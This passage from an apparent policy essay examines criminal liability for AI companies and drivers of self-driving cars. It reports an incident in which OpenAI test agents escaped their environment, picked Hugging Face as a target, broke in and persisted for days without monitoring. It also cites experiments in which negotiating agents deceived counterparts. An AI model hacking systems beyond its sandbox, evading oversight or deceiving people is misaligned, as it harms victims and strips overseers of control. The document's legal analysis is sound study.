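Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. According to the complaint, Anthropic also told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

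These warnings make it hard for the companies to say that nobody foresaw a serious risk. They are weaker evidence that a particular model is dangerous now, because Altman and Amodei were talking about AI's future in general. Using the warnings in court could discourage executives from speaking openly about risks. But Anthropic's statement to investors is harder to withhold, because American law requires companies selling shares to disclose important risks.

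To bring such a claim in California, the groups also have to show that the companies' conduct cost them money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. California's supreme court accepted this kind of loss in a 2023 case about a health insurer, but the groups still have to prove that they suffered it.

A halt is much harsher than strict liability, which lets a company continue as long as it pays for the harm. A halt would also prevent the benefits of new models, including any that made AI safer, and it would not stop companies outside the court's reach.

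Some states want narrower orders. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November. After Florida filed its request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In October, eight other states sued OpenAI and asked courts to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

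## What punishment could mean for a company whose agent does harm

If a bookkeeper had emptied the florist's account, the bookkeeper could have gone to prison. An AI agent can't, and neither can the accounting firm that runs it. But courts convict companies every year, and a convicted company can lose money, contracts and some of its freedom to run its own business. An agent's operator could therefore face the same penalties as a guilty employer.

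A prosecution also doesn't depend on the victim bringing a case. Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) considers that a rational choice for a smaller company that relies on the rest of the industry. Slabe argues that damages only move money between two parties, while a conviction publicly condemns what the company did.

### How a crime becomes a company's crime

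A company acts through people, so the law needs a rule for deciding whose acts and thoughts count as the company's. American federal courts adapted theirs from the law on employers' liability for accidents, so a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The benefit requirement is easy to meet. Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, cites rulings that the employee only has to try to benefit the company, even if the attempt fails.

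Some courts also add together what different employees know. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The court reasoned that if each of three employees knows a different part of a reporting rule, the bank knows the whole rule. This could help someone prosecuting OpenAI, where one team knew in May that agents had reached the internet but the leaders who handled the July crash didn't know the agents had been communicating. But nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in while it was happening, so combining employees' knowledge wouldn't show that the company knew about it then.

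To convict a company, British law used to require the guilt of someone who was its "directing mind and will", which in a large company meant almost nobody outside the boardroom. In 1971 Tesco escaped conviction after one of its shops charged full price for washing powder that its posters advertised at a discount, because the shop's manager was too junior to count as the company. Parliament relaxed the test for economic crimes in 2023. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended the new rule to all offences, according to CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

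Under a rule in force since June 29, 2026, a company also commits any offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, Osborne Clarke explains. The manager's job title doesn't matter. Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a senior manager as someone who actually manages a substantial part of the organisation's activities or plays a significant role in decisions about them. The rule also covers some foreign companies, according to O'Melveny's *Section 250 Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). But a senior manager must be an individual, so an AI agent wouldn't qualify even if it ran a whole department.

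To convict a company, an American prosecutor needs a guilty employee and a British one needs a guilty senior manager, so neither can succeed when no human had the state of mind the crime requires.

### Three proposals

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, would treat a company's AI much as the law treats its employees. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) would let courts treat some AI conduct as intentional, but in criminal cases would have them judge the people who deployed the AI. Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer who researches AI liability, proposes a new offence of failing to prevent harm by AI.

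| | Diamantis | Gervais and Nay | Slabe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes the company guilty | It controlled and benefited from an AI that did something criminal, and it had the required mental state | Its people deployed the AI while consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk | It developed and deployed an AI that caused harm above a set threshold |
| Who has to prove what | The prosecution proves everything | The prosecution proves everything | The prosecution proves the harm and the link to the company, and the company proves its precautions |
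| Main defence | It lacked control, benefit or a guilty state of mind | It was unaware of the risk, or the risk was justified | It took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence |

### Treating the AI as an employee

In Diamantis's test, a company controls an AI if it can, for example, design, monitor, modify, override or shut it down. The company benefits if it claims a substantial share of what the AI produces. Diamantis requires both because either alone would cover too many companies. For example, a firm that uses a search engine benefits from it but cannot stop it from breaking the law.

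This test attributes only the act to the company, so a prosecutor also needs a way to establish the company's state of mind. On Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Diamantis called for "legal parity" between misconduct by employees and by algorithms. If a company uses algorithms in place of employees, a court would ask what state of mind it would find if employees had behaved the same way. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, describes the method as inferring a company's state of mind from its acts and the surrounding circumstances, as courts do with people. In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), Diamantis wrote that a company should be liable for the algorithms it employs just as if they were human employees.

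By these criteria, OpenAI would probably be guilty. It designed the agents, could shut them down and wanted the results of the test. It still controlled the agents after losing track of them, just as an employer that loses track of its staff is still their employer. If employees had broken into Hugging Face and one had called the attack "arguably unauthorized", a court would easily find that they knew they had no permission.

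Slabe objects that the employee rule ignores a company's precautions, and that a pattern of conduct may be difficult and expensive to prove. The first objection applies better to the 2022 version than to the 2021 one, in which Diamantis requires separate proof that the company was at fault. But the 2021 article leaves open how to measure fault. This is the least settled part of the proposal, and the verdict could depend on it. A court might compare the company with an average company of the same kind, or ask whether its culture encouraged the crime. On the culture test, California's disputed allegation that OpenAI puts growth ahead of safety would matter more than anything the agents wrote.

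Diamantis (2023) later set out criteria for a good liability rule in *Vicarious Liability for AI*, including just outcomes for victims and a realistic chance of adoption. He concluded that most available liability models do not meet them.

### Judging the decision to deploy

Gervais and Nay point out that courts never observe intentions directly. They infer a person's intention from conduct, and they attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay list five factors for deciding when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional:

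- how much the AI did on its own initiative
- whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting was, or how vulnerable the people it dealt with

They tested the second factor by giving agents tasks in which one approach after another failed. In 50 trials, no agent drifted from its goal, although some gave up on the task. In a second experiment, agents negotiating a deal used deception, such as inventing limits on what they could offer.

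OpenAI's agents closely fit the first two factors, since they chose Hugging Face as a target themselves and kept going for days. The third factor is irrelevant because nobody at Hugging Face trusted the agents, and the fourth is weaker than usual because the agents wrote out their reasoning. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) note in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* that no recognised legal test includes these factors yet.

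Even if a court in a civil case found the attack intentional, Gervais and Nay would not convict anyone on that basis. They think criminal punishment makes sense only for someone who can be blamed and punished in a morally meaningful way. They would instead ask whether people at the company were reckless in deploying the AI. An AI's behaviour can help answer that, because a company will find it harder to claim it was unaware of the risk once experiments have shown that agents work around obstacles to their goals. Similarly, *Operational Agency* proposes using an AI's pursuit of goals, its predictions and its safeguards as evidence of the intent, foresight and care of the people behind it.

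A prosecutor would rely on the signs OpenAI's staff saw in May and on its decision to resume the hacking tests after the July crash. The defence would answer that the leaders handling the crash didn't know what the agents had been doing, and that recklessness requires actual awareness of the risk. The prosecutor would also need a crime to charge. American hacking law requires intentional access even where it punishes reckless damage. The Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on, has an offence of reckless endangerment, but it covers only the risk of death or serious injury.

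Gervais and Nay therefore suggest that legislators could create endangerment offences for deploying inadequately controlled AI, even when nobody is harmed. If OpenAI's decision to resume the tests was reckless, the company could have been guilty of such an offence even if every agent had stayed inside the test environment. The law would then treat careless companies alike whether or not their carelessness caused harm. But Gervais and Nay warn that a broad offence could discourage innovation, and they want criminal law to remain a backstop to civil claims and regulation.

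### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe's model is section 199 of the UK's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*. It makes a large organisation guilty if an employee, agent or other person working for it commits fraud to benefit the organisation or its clients. An organisation is large if it has at least two of the following: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million and more than 250 employees. The organisation has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures for preventing fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. The offence took effect on September 1, 2025, and carries an unlimited fine, according to Birketts' *New failure to prevent fraud*.

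Suppose a salesperson at a large energy company lies to pensioners about their bills to win new contracts. Under section 199, the company is guilty even if its directors knew nothing, unless it can show that it trained its sales staff properly and checked on them. If an AI agent told the same lies, section 199 wouldn't apply, because fraud requires a dishonest person.

Slabe's offence would remove that requirement. A prosecutor would have to prove only that the AI caused enough harm and that the defendant had both developed and deployed it. Running a system internally would count as deployment. To avoid conviction, the company would have to prove that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe describes this as a negligence offence and argues that the company should have to prove its care because it holds the evidence. American law already punishes some failures to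 take precautions. Congress made it a crime for a bank to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, and TD Bank pleaded guilty to such a failure in 2024.

OpenAI developed the agents and ran them, so it meets the second condition. It meets the first only if the harm reaches the threshold, which Slabe leaves to legislators. A trial would then be mostly about OpenAI's precautions. The company could point to its earlier checks of the isolated environment, but it would have to explain why monitoring was missing and why the May warning signs didn't reach the people handling the crash. Its defence looks weak on the facts it has admitted.

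The offence wouldn't apply to the florist's accountants, who deployed an agent but didn't develop it. A legislature that wanted parity for operators would have to replace "developed and deployed" with "deployed".

A drawback of making the company prove its care is that it loses when the evidence is evenly balanced, so the state condemns it for carelessness that nobody has proved. A milder rule would require the company only to produce evidence of its precautions, and the prosecution would then have to disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. This would keep much of the benefit, because the company would still have to disclose its records to use the defence.

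### Punishment without blame

In the late 1940s, Joseph Morissette took rusting bomb casings from an American air force practice range and sold them for $84. He said he thought the government had abandoned them. A court convicted him of stealing government property, but the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1952 because the trial judge had not let the jury consider whether he meant to steal. The Court has accepted conviction without fault mostly for regulatory offences with modest penalties.

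Slabe uses the same principle to reject strict criminal liability for AI companies. A conviction condemns the defendant, and the public will take that condemnation less seriously if courts also convict companies that did everything right. Gervais and Nay likewise worry that stretching the mental element too far would damage the credibility of criminal law.

One good objection to copying the American employee rule for AI agents is that courts can already use it to convict a careful company whose employee ignored its instructions. Diamantis reports near-universal agreement among scholars that the rule measures corporate fault badly. Extending it to agents would treat people and software equally, but it would also apply a rule that scholars criticize to more cases.

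However, parity doesn't require that rule. Section 199 already makes a company liable for failing to prevent its employees' fraud, but a company that took careful precautions has a defence. If the same approach applied to harm by agents, a company would face comparable consequences in both cases.

### When executives answer personally

A company can't go to prison, but its executives can. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Joseph Dotterweich, the head of a small drug company that had shipped mislabelled and substandard medicines. The prosecution didn't have to prove that he knew about the shipments. The jury had convicted him but failed to agree on whether the company was guilty.

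The Court applied the same principle to a much larger business in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, and Park said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. He was convicted and fined $250. The Court upheld the conviction because his position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent the problem. An executive who was powerless to prevent it would have had a defence.

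Courts have applied the doctrine mainly to food and drug laws and some other public health rules. Prison is rare, though in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two executives of an egg company whose eggs had caused a salmonella outbreak. The doctrine also doesn't cover crimes that require intent, so prosecutors couldn't use it to charge OpenAI's executives with hacking.

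If Congress created an AI offence on the *Park* model, the leaders who handled OpenAI's July crash couldn't defend themselves by saying they didn't know what the agents had been doing. The court would ask who had the power to demand monitoring or stop the tests. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026) suggests that the threat of prosecution might lead executives to adopt more and stronger safety measures. It would give them a reason to ask more questions, but it could also make capable people refuse jobs that carry responsibility for safety, because prosecutors would charge whoever held them.

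Some countries already allow prison sentences for comparable failures. Under the Australian workplace manslaughter laws that Slabe worked on, a company officer can get up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a worker's death. Those laws require negligence, so officers are liable for their own conduct and not merely because of their position.

### What a court could impose

Companies are usually punished with fines. The federal maximum can rise to twice the victim's loss, so if Hugging Face had lost $5 million, OpenAI could have been fined up to $10 million. That would matter little to a company that investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars. Disgorgement, which takes away the profit from wrongdoing, would take even less because the attack produced no profit.

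A court can also put a company on probation and make it run a compliance programme under supervision. This changes how the company operates, but it doesn't always prevent further harm. In January 2017 a judge fined the Californian utility PG&E $3 million and put it on probation for five years for crimes that investigators found after one of its gas pipelines exploded and killed eight people. During the probation, its power lines started the 2018 Camp Fire, and it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and was fined about $3.5 million. The judge called PG&E "a continuing menace to California" when the probation ended in 2022.

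Withdrawing a model could hurt an AI company more than most fines. American regulators have ordered something similar in civil cases. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. But withdrawal also punishes customers who use the model harmlessly. It might be excessive in OpenAI's case, because the company found its agents far less likely to attack when they ran as they do in the public ChatGPT. An order to monitor every hacking test would address what went wrong more directly.

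Suspending a company from some of its activities is the punishment closest to prison, because both restrict what an offender can do for a time. The US government barred BP from new federal contracts for more than a year after the company admitted crimes over the Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed 11 workers. A court could similarly forbid an AI company from testing hacking agents until an outside inspector approved its safeguards.

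Dissolution, sometimes called the corporate death penalty, ends the company. American states can ask a court to dissolve a company that seriously abuses its legal powers, but judges are reluctant to order it. New York's attorney general tried to dissolve the National Rifle Association in 2020, alleging that its leaders had misused its money. A judge rejected that part of the case in 2022, partly because less drastic remedies could deal with the problem. Dissolving an AI company might also achieve little, since another company could buy its models and hire its researchers.

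### What companies face when people break the law

If companies answer for their AI agents as employers do for their staff, they will be punished no more severely than employers are. American federal courts sentenced 4,946 organisations in the 30 years to 2021, according to the US Sentencing Commission, or about 165 a year, and the recent figure is lower. About 90% of those organisations had no compliance programme, and only 11 received a lighter punishment for having an effective one. This may be because companies with good programmes commit fewer crimes, or because prosecutors seldom charge them.

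Prosecutors often settle with large companies through a deferred prosecution agreement. They file a charge but suspend it, typically for about three years, while the company pays a penalty, cooperates and reforms itself. If the company keeps its promises, they drop the charge. In a non-prosecution agreement, they don't file a charge. The US Justice Department made about 100 agreements of both kinds in 2015, when it was dealing with dozens of Swiss banks over tax evasion, and has made a few dozen or fewer in most years since. Britain adopted deferred prosecution agreements in 2014, and its prosecutors concluded 13 between 2015 and 2023.

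American prosecutors became more cautious about convicting large companies after the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron, and soon afterwards it gave up auditing public companies. Most of its 85,000 employees worldwide had nothing to do with Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had already collapsed.

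Boeing's case shows how far this caution can go. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived regulators about the plane's software, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. Prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. In 2025 prosecutors made a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing, and the judge reluctantly dismissed the charge.

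Justice Department guidance tells prosecutors what to weigh before charging a company. Several of the factors can be applied to OpenAI:

| Factor | How it applies to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Seriousness of the offence | For charges: the agents reached customer data, passwords and source code |
| Past misconduct | For charges, if California can prove more than 80 earlier losses of control |
| Disclosure | Mixed: OpenAI admitted its role within days, but confirmed the German wiki hijacking only after a press report |
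| Cooperation | Disputed: OpenAI worked with Hugging Face, but California says it answered subpoenas with redacted messages |
| Precautions at the time | For charges: the monitoring software was not running on the tests |
| Repairs since | Against charges: OpenAI has improved its monitoring |
| Harm to innocent people | Against charges: a conviction could hurt employees and customers |
| Other remedies | Against charges: California is already suing |

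The guidance also covers how widespread the wrongdoing was, whether managers took part, whether prosecuting individuals would be enough and what the victims need. Even if the law counted the agents' acts and states of mind as OpenAI's, prosecutors might well offer the company a deferred prosecution agreement with a penalty and supervised reforms. California is already seeking penalties and court orders in its civil case, so making OpenAI answer for its agents as employers answer for their employees might change the practical outcome very little.

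Treating a company that runs an AI agent like an employer wouldn't make up for the lost deterrent when there is no employee to prosecute. Prosecutors can be lenient with a company partly because they can charge the person who committed the crime. With an agent there may be nobody else to charge, which is a reason to be less lenient with its operator than with an ordinary employer.

Offences of failing to prevent a crime, such as the one Britain created for bribery in 2010, have also produced few convictions. Slabe accepts this, but in his view their purpose is to change how companies behave before anything goes wrong. Skansen Interiors, a London refurbishment firm with about 30 employees, was one of the few companies to put its precautions before a jury. It had reported the bribery itself and argued that its procedures were adequate for so small a business. The jury convicted it in 2018,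 but by then the company had stopped trading and had no assets, so the judge imposed no punishment. An AI company that ran its riskiest tests through a subsidiary with little money could leave a court in the same position, unless the law also made the parent company answer for those tests.

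## What driverless cars show about holding machines to a human standard

Machines have been driving in public for longer than they have done any other job that people need a license to do. Prosecutors, juries and regulators have already had to respond when a self-driving car hurt somebody, and researchers can now compare these cars' crash rates with those of human drivers.

### A careful person, an average person or the best machine

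Suppose average drivers have 100 injury crashes over a certain distance, careful drivers have 40, and the best driverless car has 20. A new company's car has 60. Replacing every driver with this car would prevent 40 crashes. The car meets the standard of an average driver but not that of a careful driver or the best driverless car.

Negligence law compares people with a careful person, so treating machines the same way would mean comparing them with a careful person too. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the same standard, requiring the government to aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

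The Law Commission had considered two alternatives to the "careful and competent" standard: a driver who never causes a crash, and a car that is safer overall than the average driver. In *Automated vehicles*, a consultation published in June 2026, the Department for Transport explains that average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The government rejected anything stricter than "careful and competent" because nobody had defined a stricter standard and adopting one might delay cars that would save lives. It also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions, because too few self-driving cars have driven in Britain to show whether they meet one.

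If every car had to be as safe as the best machine, a new company's car would be kept off the road until it caught up, even if it was already safer than a careful driver. But the comparison has some appeal in individual cases. If a car hits a pedestrian its sensors could detect in the dark, it is a poor excuse that a human driver would have missed the pedestrian.

Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, proposes using the human standard to encourage automation. Abbott argues that manufacturers are probably strictly liable when their machines injure people, while human drivers are liable only if they were careless, which could discourage companies from replacing drivers with safer machines. Under this proposal, a manufacturer that proved its machine was safer than a reasonable person would be liable only for negligence. The court would judge what the machine did, not how the company designed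 it.

Suppose a child runs out from behind a van and a driverless car can't stop in time. If a careful driver couldn't have stopped either, the manufacturer would owe nothing. If the car had run a red light, the manufacturer would have to pay, and the family wouldn't need to find the fault in the software. These outcomes are close to those under the parity rule. However, American courts already judge most claims of defective design by a test similar to negligence, so the disadvantage that worries Abbott may be smaller than it looks.

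Once machines are safer than people, Abbott would judge people against machines. A driver who hit a cyclist at night could then be negligent for missing what a driverless car would have detected, even if the driver was looking carefully. This rule would push people to let machines drive, but it would also make them legally careless for lacking abilities that no human has.

### Who answers when a British car drives itself

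The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires each self-driving car to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for making sure that the car keeps driving safely and legally. The person at the controls while the car drives itself is the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence through the way it drives. If the car signals for the person to take over, this immunity ends once the time allowed runs out. If nobody in the car is ready to drive, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with any problems.

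The car commits a "traffic infraction" if it does anything that would be an offence with a person in control. The Act assumes that nothing can be proved about that person's state of mind. Running a red light still counts, because a human driver commits that offence whatever they were thinking. The government can then fine the company, order it to prevent similar infractions, make it compensate other road users, or suspend the car's authorisation. Parliament has therefore attributed the car's acts to a company without requiring any finding about the software's state of mind.

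These are civil penalties. The Act reserves criminal punishment for offences such as misleading the government about safety, which carries up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that accurate information would have warned about.

CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that victims claim from the car's insurer under a separate 2018 law. The insurer pays for harm the car causes while driving itself, even if nobody was careless, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim of a human driver normally has to prove carelessness. So although Britain holds the car to the standard of a careful human driver, the people it injures can get compensation more easily than those injured by a human driver.

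Most of this is still a plan. The government expects the full system to be ready by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026).

### The Uber death in Arizona

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was wheeling a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not correctly classify her or predict that she would cross the car's path, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). At about 40 miles an hour, a car travels more than 300 feet in 5.6 seconds, roughly twice the distance a driver needs to stop.

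Uber had switched off the automatic emergency braking and relied on a backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to step in. Vasquez was looking down. The authorities said she was streaming a television show on her phone, while her lawyers said she was looking at work messages.

The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks badly and supervised its backup drivers poorly. Uber settled with Herzberg's family. A county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, as Meyer reported in *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian’s Self-Driving Car Death* (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

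An ordinary driver who killed a pedestrian while watching television could have faced the same charge, so the law treated Vasquez much like any other driver. An ordinary employer would probably have escaped prosecution, as Uber did, but Uber had also built the software that was driving the car. If a person had seen Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and never braked, prosecutors would have wanted to know why. They brought no charge over the software's failure to brake or Uber's decision to switch off the system that might have done so.

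### Cruise in San Francisco

Arizona's prosecutors could charge Vasquez because Uber had put a person in the driver's seat. A car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was empty when it hurt a pedestrian in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. Local News Matters (2024) reports that a human driver had hit the woman as she crossed against a red light, knocked her into the Cruise car's path and fled.

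The Cruise car ran over the woman and stopped. It didn't detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. The next morning, Cruise employees tried to show federal regulators a video of the crash, but the part showing the dragging didn't play. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, says the company gave the regulators a full copy that day but left the dragging out of its written report and never corrected the report.

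California took away Cruise's permit to run driverless cars, and the company stopped operating. A state regulator fined it $112,500 over allegations of a cover-up, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving federal regulators a false record to influence their investigation of the 2023 crash, but the charge did not cover the crash itself. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 and accept three years of supervision in return for a deferred prosecution.

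A person driving the Cruise car would probably not have been charged for the first impact, because another driver had thrown the woman in front of it. Driving on would have been harder to excuse, because engineers Cruise hired to study the crash concluded that an attentive person would have realised something had happened and checked before moving. A driver who carried on might have been charged with reckless driving and, if they had misled investigators as Cruise did, could also have been guilty of a crime for that.

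Prosecutors could bring the federal case because the people who wrote the report knew about the dragging. Nobody at Cruise had meant the car to drag anyone. As with the OpenAI intrusion, a guilty state of mind was much easier to find in people's actions than in the machine's.

Losing the permit cost Cruise far more than the fines. It was also harsher than a person's punishment in one respect, because California stopped the whole fleet, while a court that suspends a careless driver's licence takes only one driver off the road. Stopping the fleet made sense because any of the cars might have made the same mistake.

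### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot can steer and control a car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

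In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Angulo won $23.1 million in compensation and Benavides' estate won $19.5 million, and that the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending.

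Three states have asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them to about $128 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla deserves no punishment, partly because the jury held McGee primarily responsible. But a company can be responsible for a third of a crash and still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment, and the victims argued that Tesla had oversold what Autopilot could do.

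If McGee had driven an ordinary car, he would probably have had to answer for the whole crash. Florida can treat a fatal lapse of attention as careless driving, which normally brings a fine and a suspended licence. Vehicular homicide requires recklessness. Juries seldom award punitive damages against a driver who was merely inattentive, and few drivers could pay $200 million.

Using Autopilot doesn't protect the driver from prosecution. In 2022, California prosecutors charged a driver with vehicular manslaughter after a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light and killed two people, NHPR reports.

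### Traffic rules when there is no driver

Police normally give a traffic ticket to the driver. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, California, stopped a car run by Waymo, Google's sister company, for making an illegal U-turn. They couldn't write a ticket because the car had no human driver.

Since July 1, 2026, Californian police have been able to send the manufacturer of a driverless car a notice of noncompliance. The notice carries no fine (Wheelfront), but the company must pass it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the officer thought the car was endangering people (California DMV, *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The DMV then investigates and decides what the company has to fix (The Washington Times, 2026). It can also limit where, how fast and in what weather the company's cars drive (California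 DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

| | Human driver in California | Driverless car in California | Self-driving car under the UK Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The driver | The manufacturer | The company responsible for its driving |
| Money | A fine, often several hundred dollars | No fine | A penalty, up to a maximum the government has yet to set |
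| Correction | Points on the licence, sometimes traffic school | Whatever repairs the DMV requires | Whatever changes the government orders |
| Loss of permission | Possible suspension after four points in a year | Limits on the fleet, or loss of the permit | Suspension or withdrawal of authorisation |

Giving fleets the same fines and points as people would work badly. Suppose a company's cars drive 100 million miles a year and break a traffic rule once in every million miles. If police caught every violation and each ticket cost $500, the company would pay $50,000 a year, which it would barely notice. But it would collect 100 points, enough to lose a licence 25 times over. A person who drove 10,000 miles a year and broke the rules at the same rate would get one point a century. A fair limit for fleets would have to depend on violations per mile.

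California's notice can lead to a software repair that corrects every car in the fleet, whereas a fine may make one driver more careful. But the company pays nothing for the original violation, so it has little reason to prevent a mistake before police notice it. A 2017 Texas law comes closer to parity with human drivers by treating the owner of the driving system as the operator under traffic rules.

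### How often driverless cars crash

The best evidence is about Waymo, which runs the largest American driverless taxi service. Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is an independent check by IIHS, a research institute that insurers fund.

| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
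| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Other main result | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death | 68% fewer crashes that a person would typically report to police |

Waymo uses police records and traffic data from the areas where it operates to estimate how many crashes local human drivers would have had over the same distance. It adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adds an estimate of the injury crashes that people never report. It estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with serious injury or death, while Waymo had about three. The comparison counts every crash a Waymo car was in, even if the other driver caused it.

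The IIHS researchers faced a different problem, because companies were reporting even tiny scrapes that a person would ignore. They read the crash reports of several companies and judged that only 22% of 736 crashes were serious enough for a typical driver to report. Their judgments involved some guesswork, but their result for injuries is very close to Waymo's own. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

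Both comparisons use all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so they show that Waymo's cars are much safer than the average driver but don't directly show that the cars meet British law's standard of a careful driver. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for careful drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. But the reduction is 82%, so careful drivers would have to avoid more than four in five of the average driver's injury crashes to do better than Waymo's cars.

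The figures are less useful for comparing deaths. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads. At that rate, only about three people would die over the distance Waymo has driven, which is too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo's figures for human drivers also leave out freeways, and the cities where it operates get little snow. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

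### Whether a safer machine deserves leniency

Liability already rewards safer cars, since a company with fewer crashes faces fewer claims. So even if driverless cars prevent most injuries, making their owners pay for the remaining ones need not be counterproductive. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, are to blame for half of them and pay $50,000 for each of those, or $2.5 million in total. A driverless car that has 18 crashes over the same distance, as Waymo's figures suggest, would cost its owner $900,000 even if the owner had to pay for every one.

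Abbott's worry is justified for machines that are only a little safer than people. The new company's car has 60 crashes, so paying for all of them would cost $3 million, more than the human drivers pay. Strict liability could then keep the car off the road, even though the car would prevent 40 crashes. If the company paid only for the crashes that a careful driver would have avoided, it would face the same rule as people and would not need special leniency.

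A good average also doesn't show what happened in a particular crash. A driver with a spotless 30-year record still has to pay after running a red light. A machine can be safer overall while repeatedly making a mistake few people would make. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, where children may be crossing. A company that could excuse such mistakes by citing its average would have less reason to find and repair them.

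The average crash rate should count for more when a regulator decides whether to suspend a fleet. Waymo reports about seven injury crashes per ten million miles for its cars and about 38 for human drivers. If average human drivers made all those journeys instead, a suspension would lead to about 31 more injury crashes over the same distance. That is a good reason to restrict only the dangerous situation, such as driving near school buses, if that would be enough, but it doesn't justify leaving an injured child without compensation.

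### What carries over to software agents

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy paper written with the Ada Lovelace Institute, applies lessons from Britain's vehicle laws to AI agents. It proposes five levels of autonomy. Users would bear most of the liability at the lowest levels, where they supervise the agent closely, and developers would bear more as users have less control. It also recommends recording what agents decide and having insurers pay victims first.

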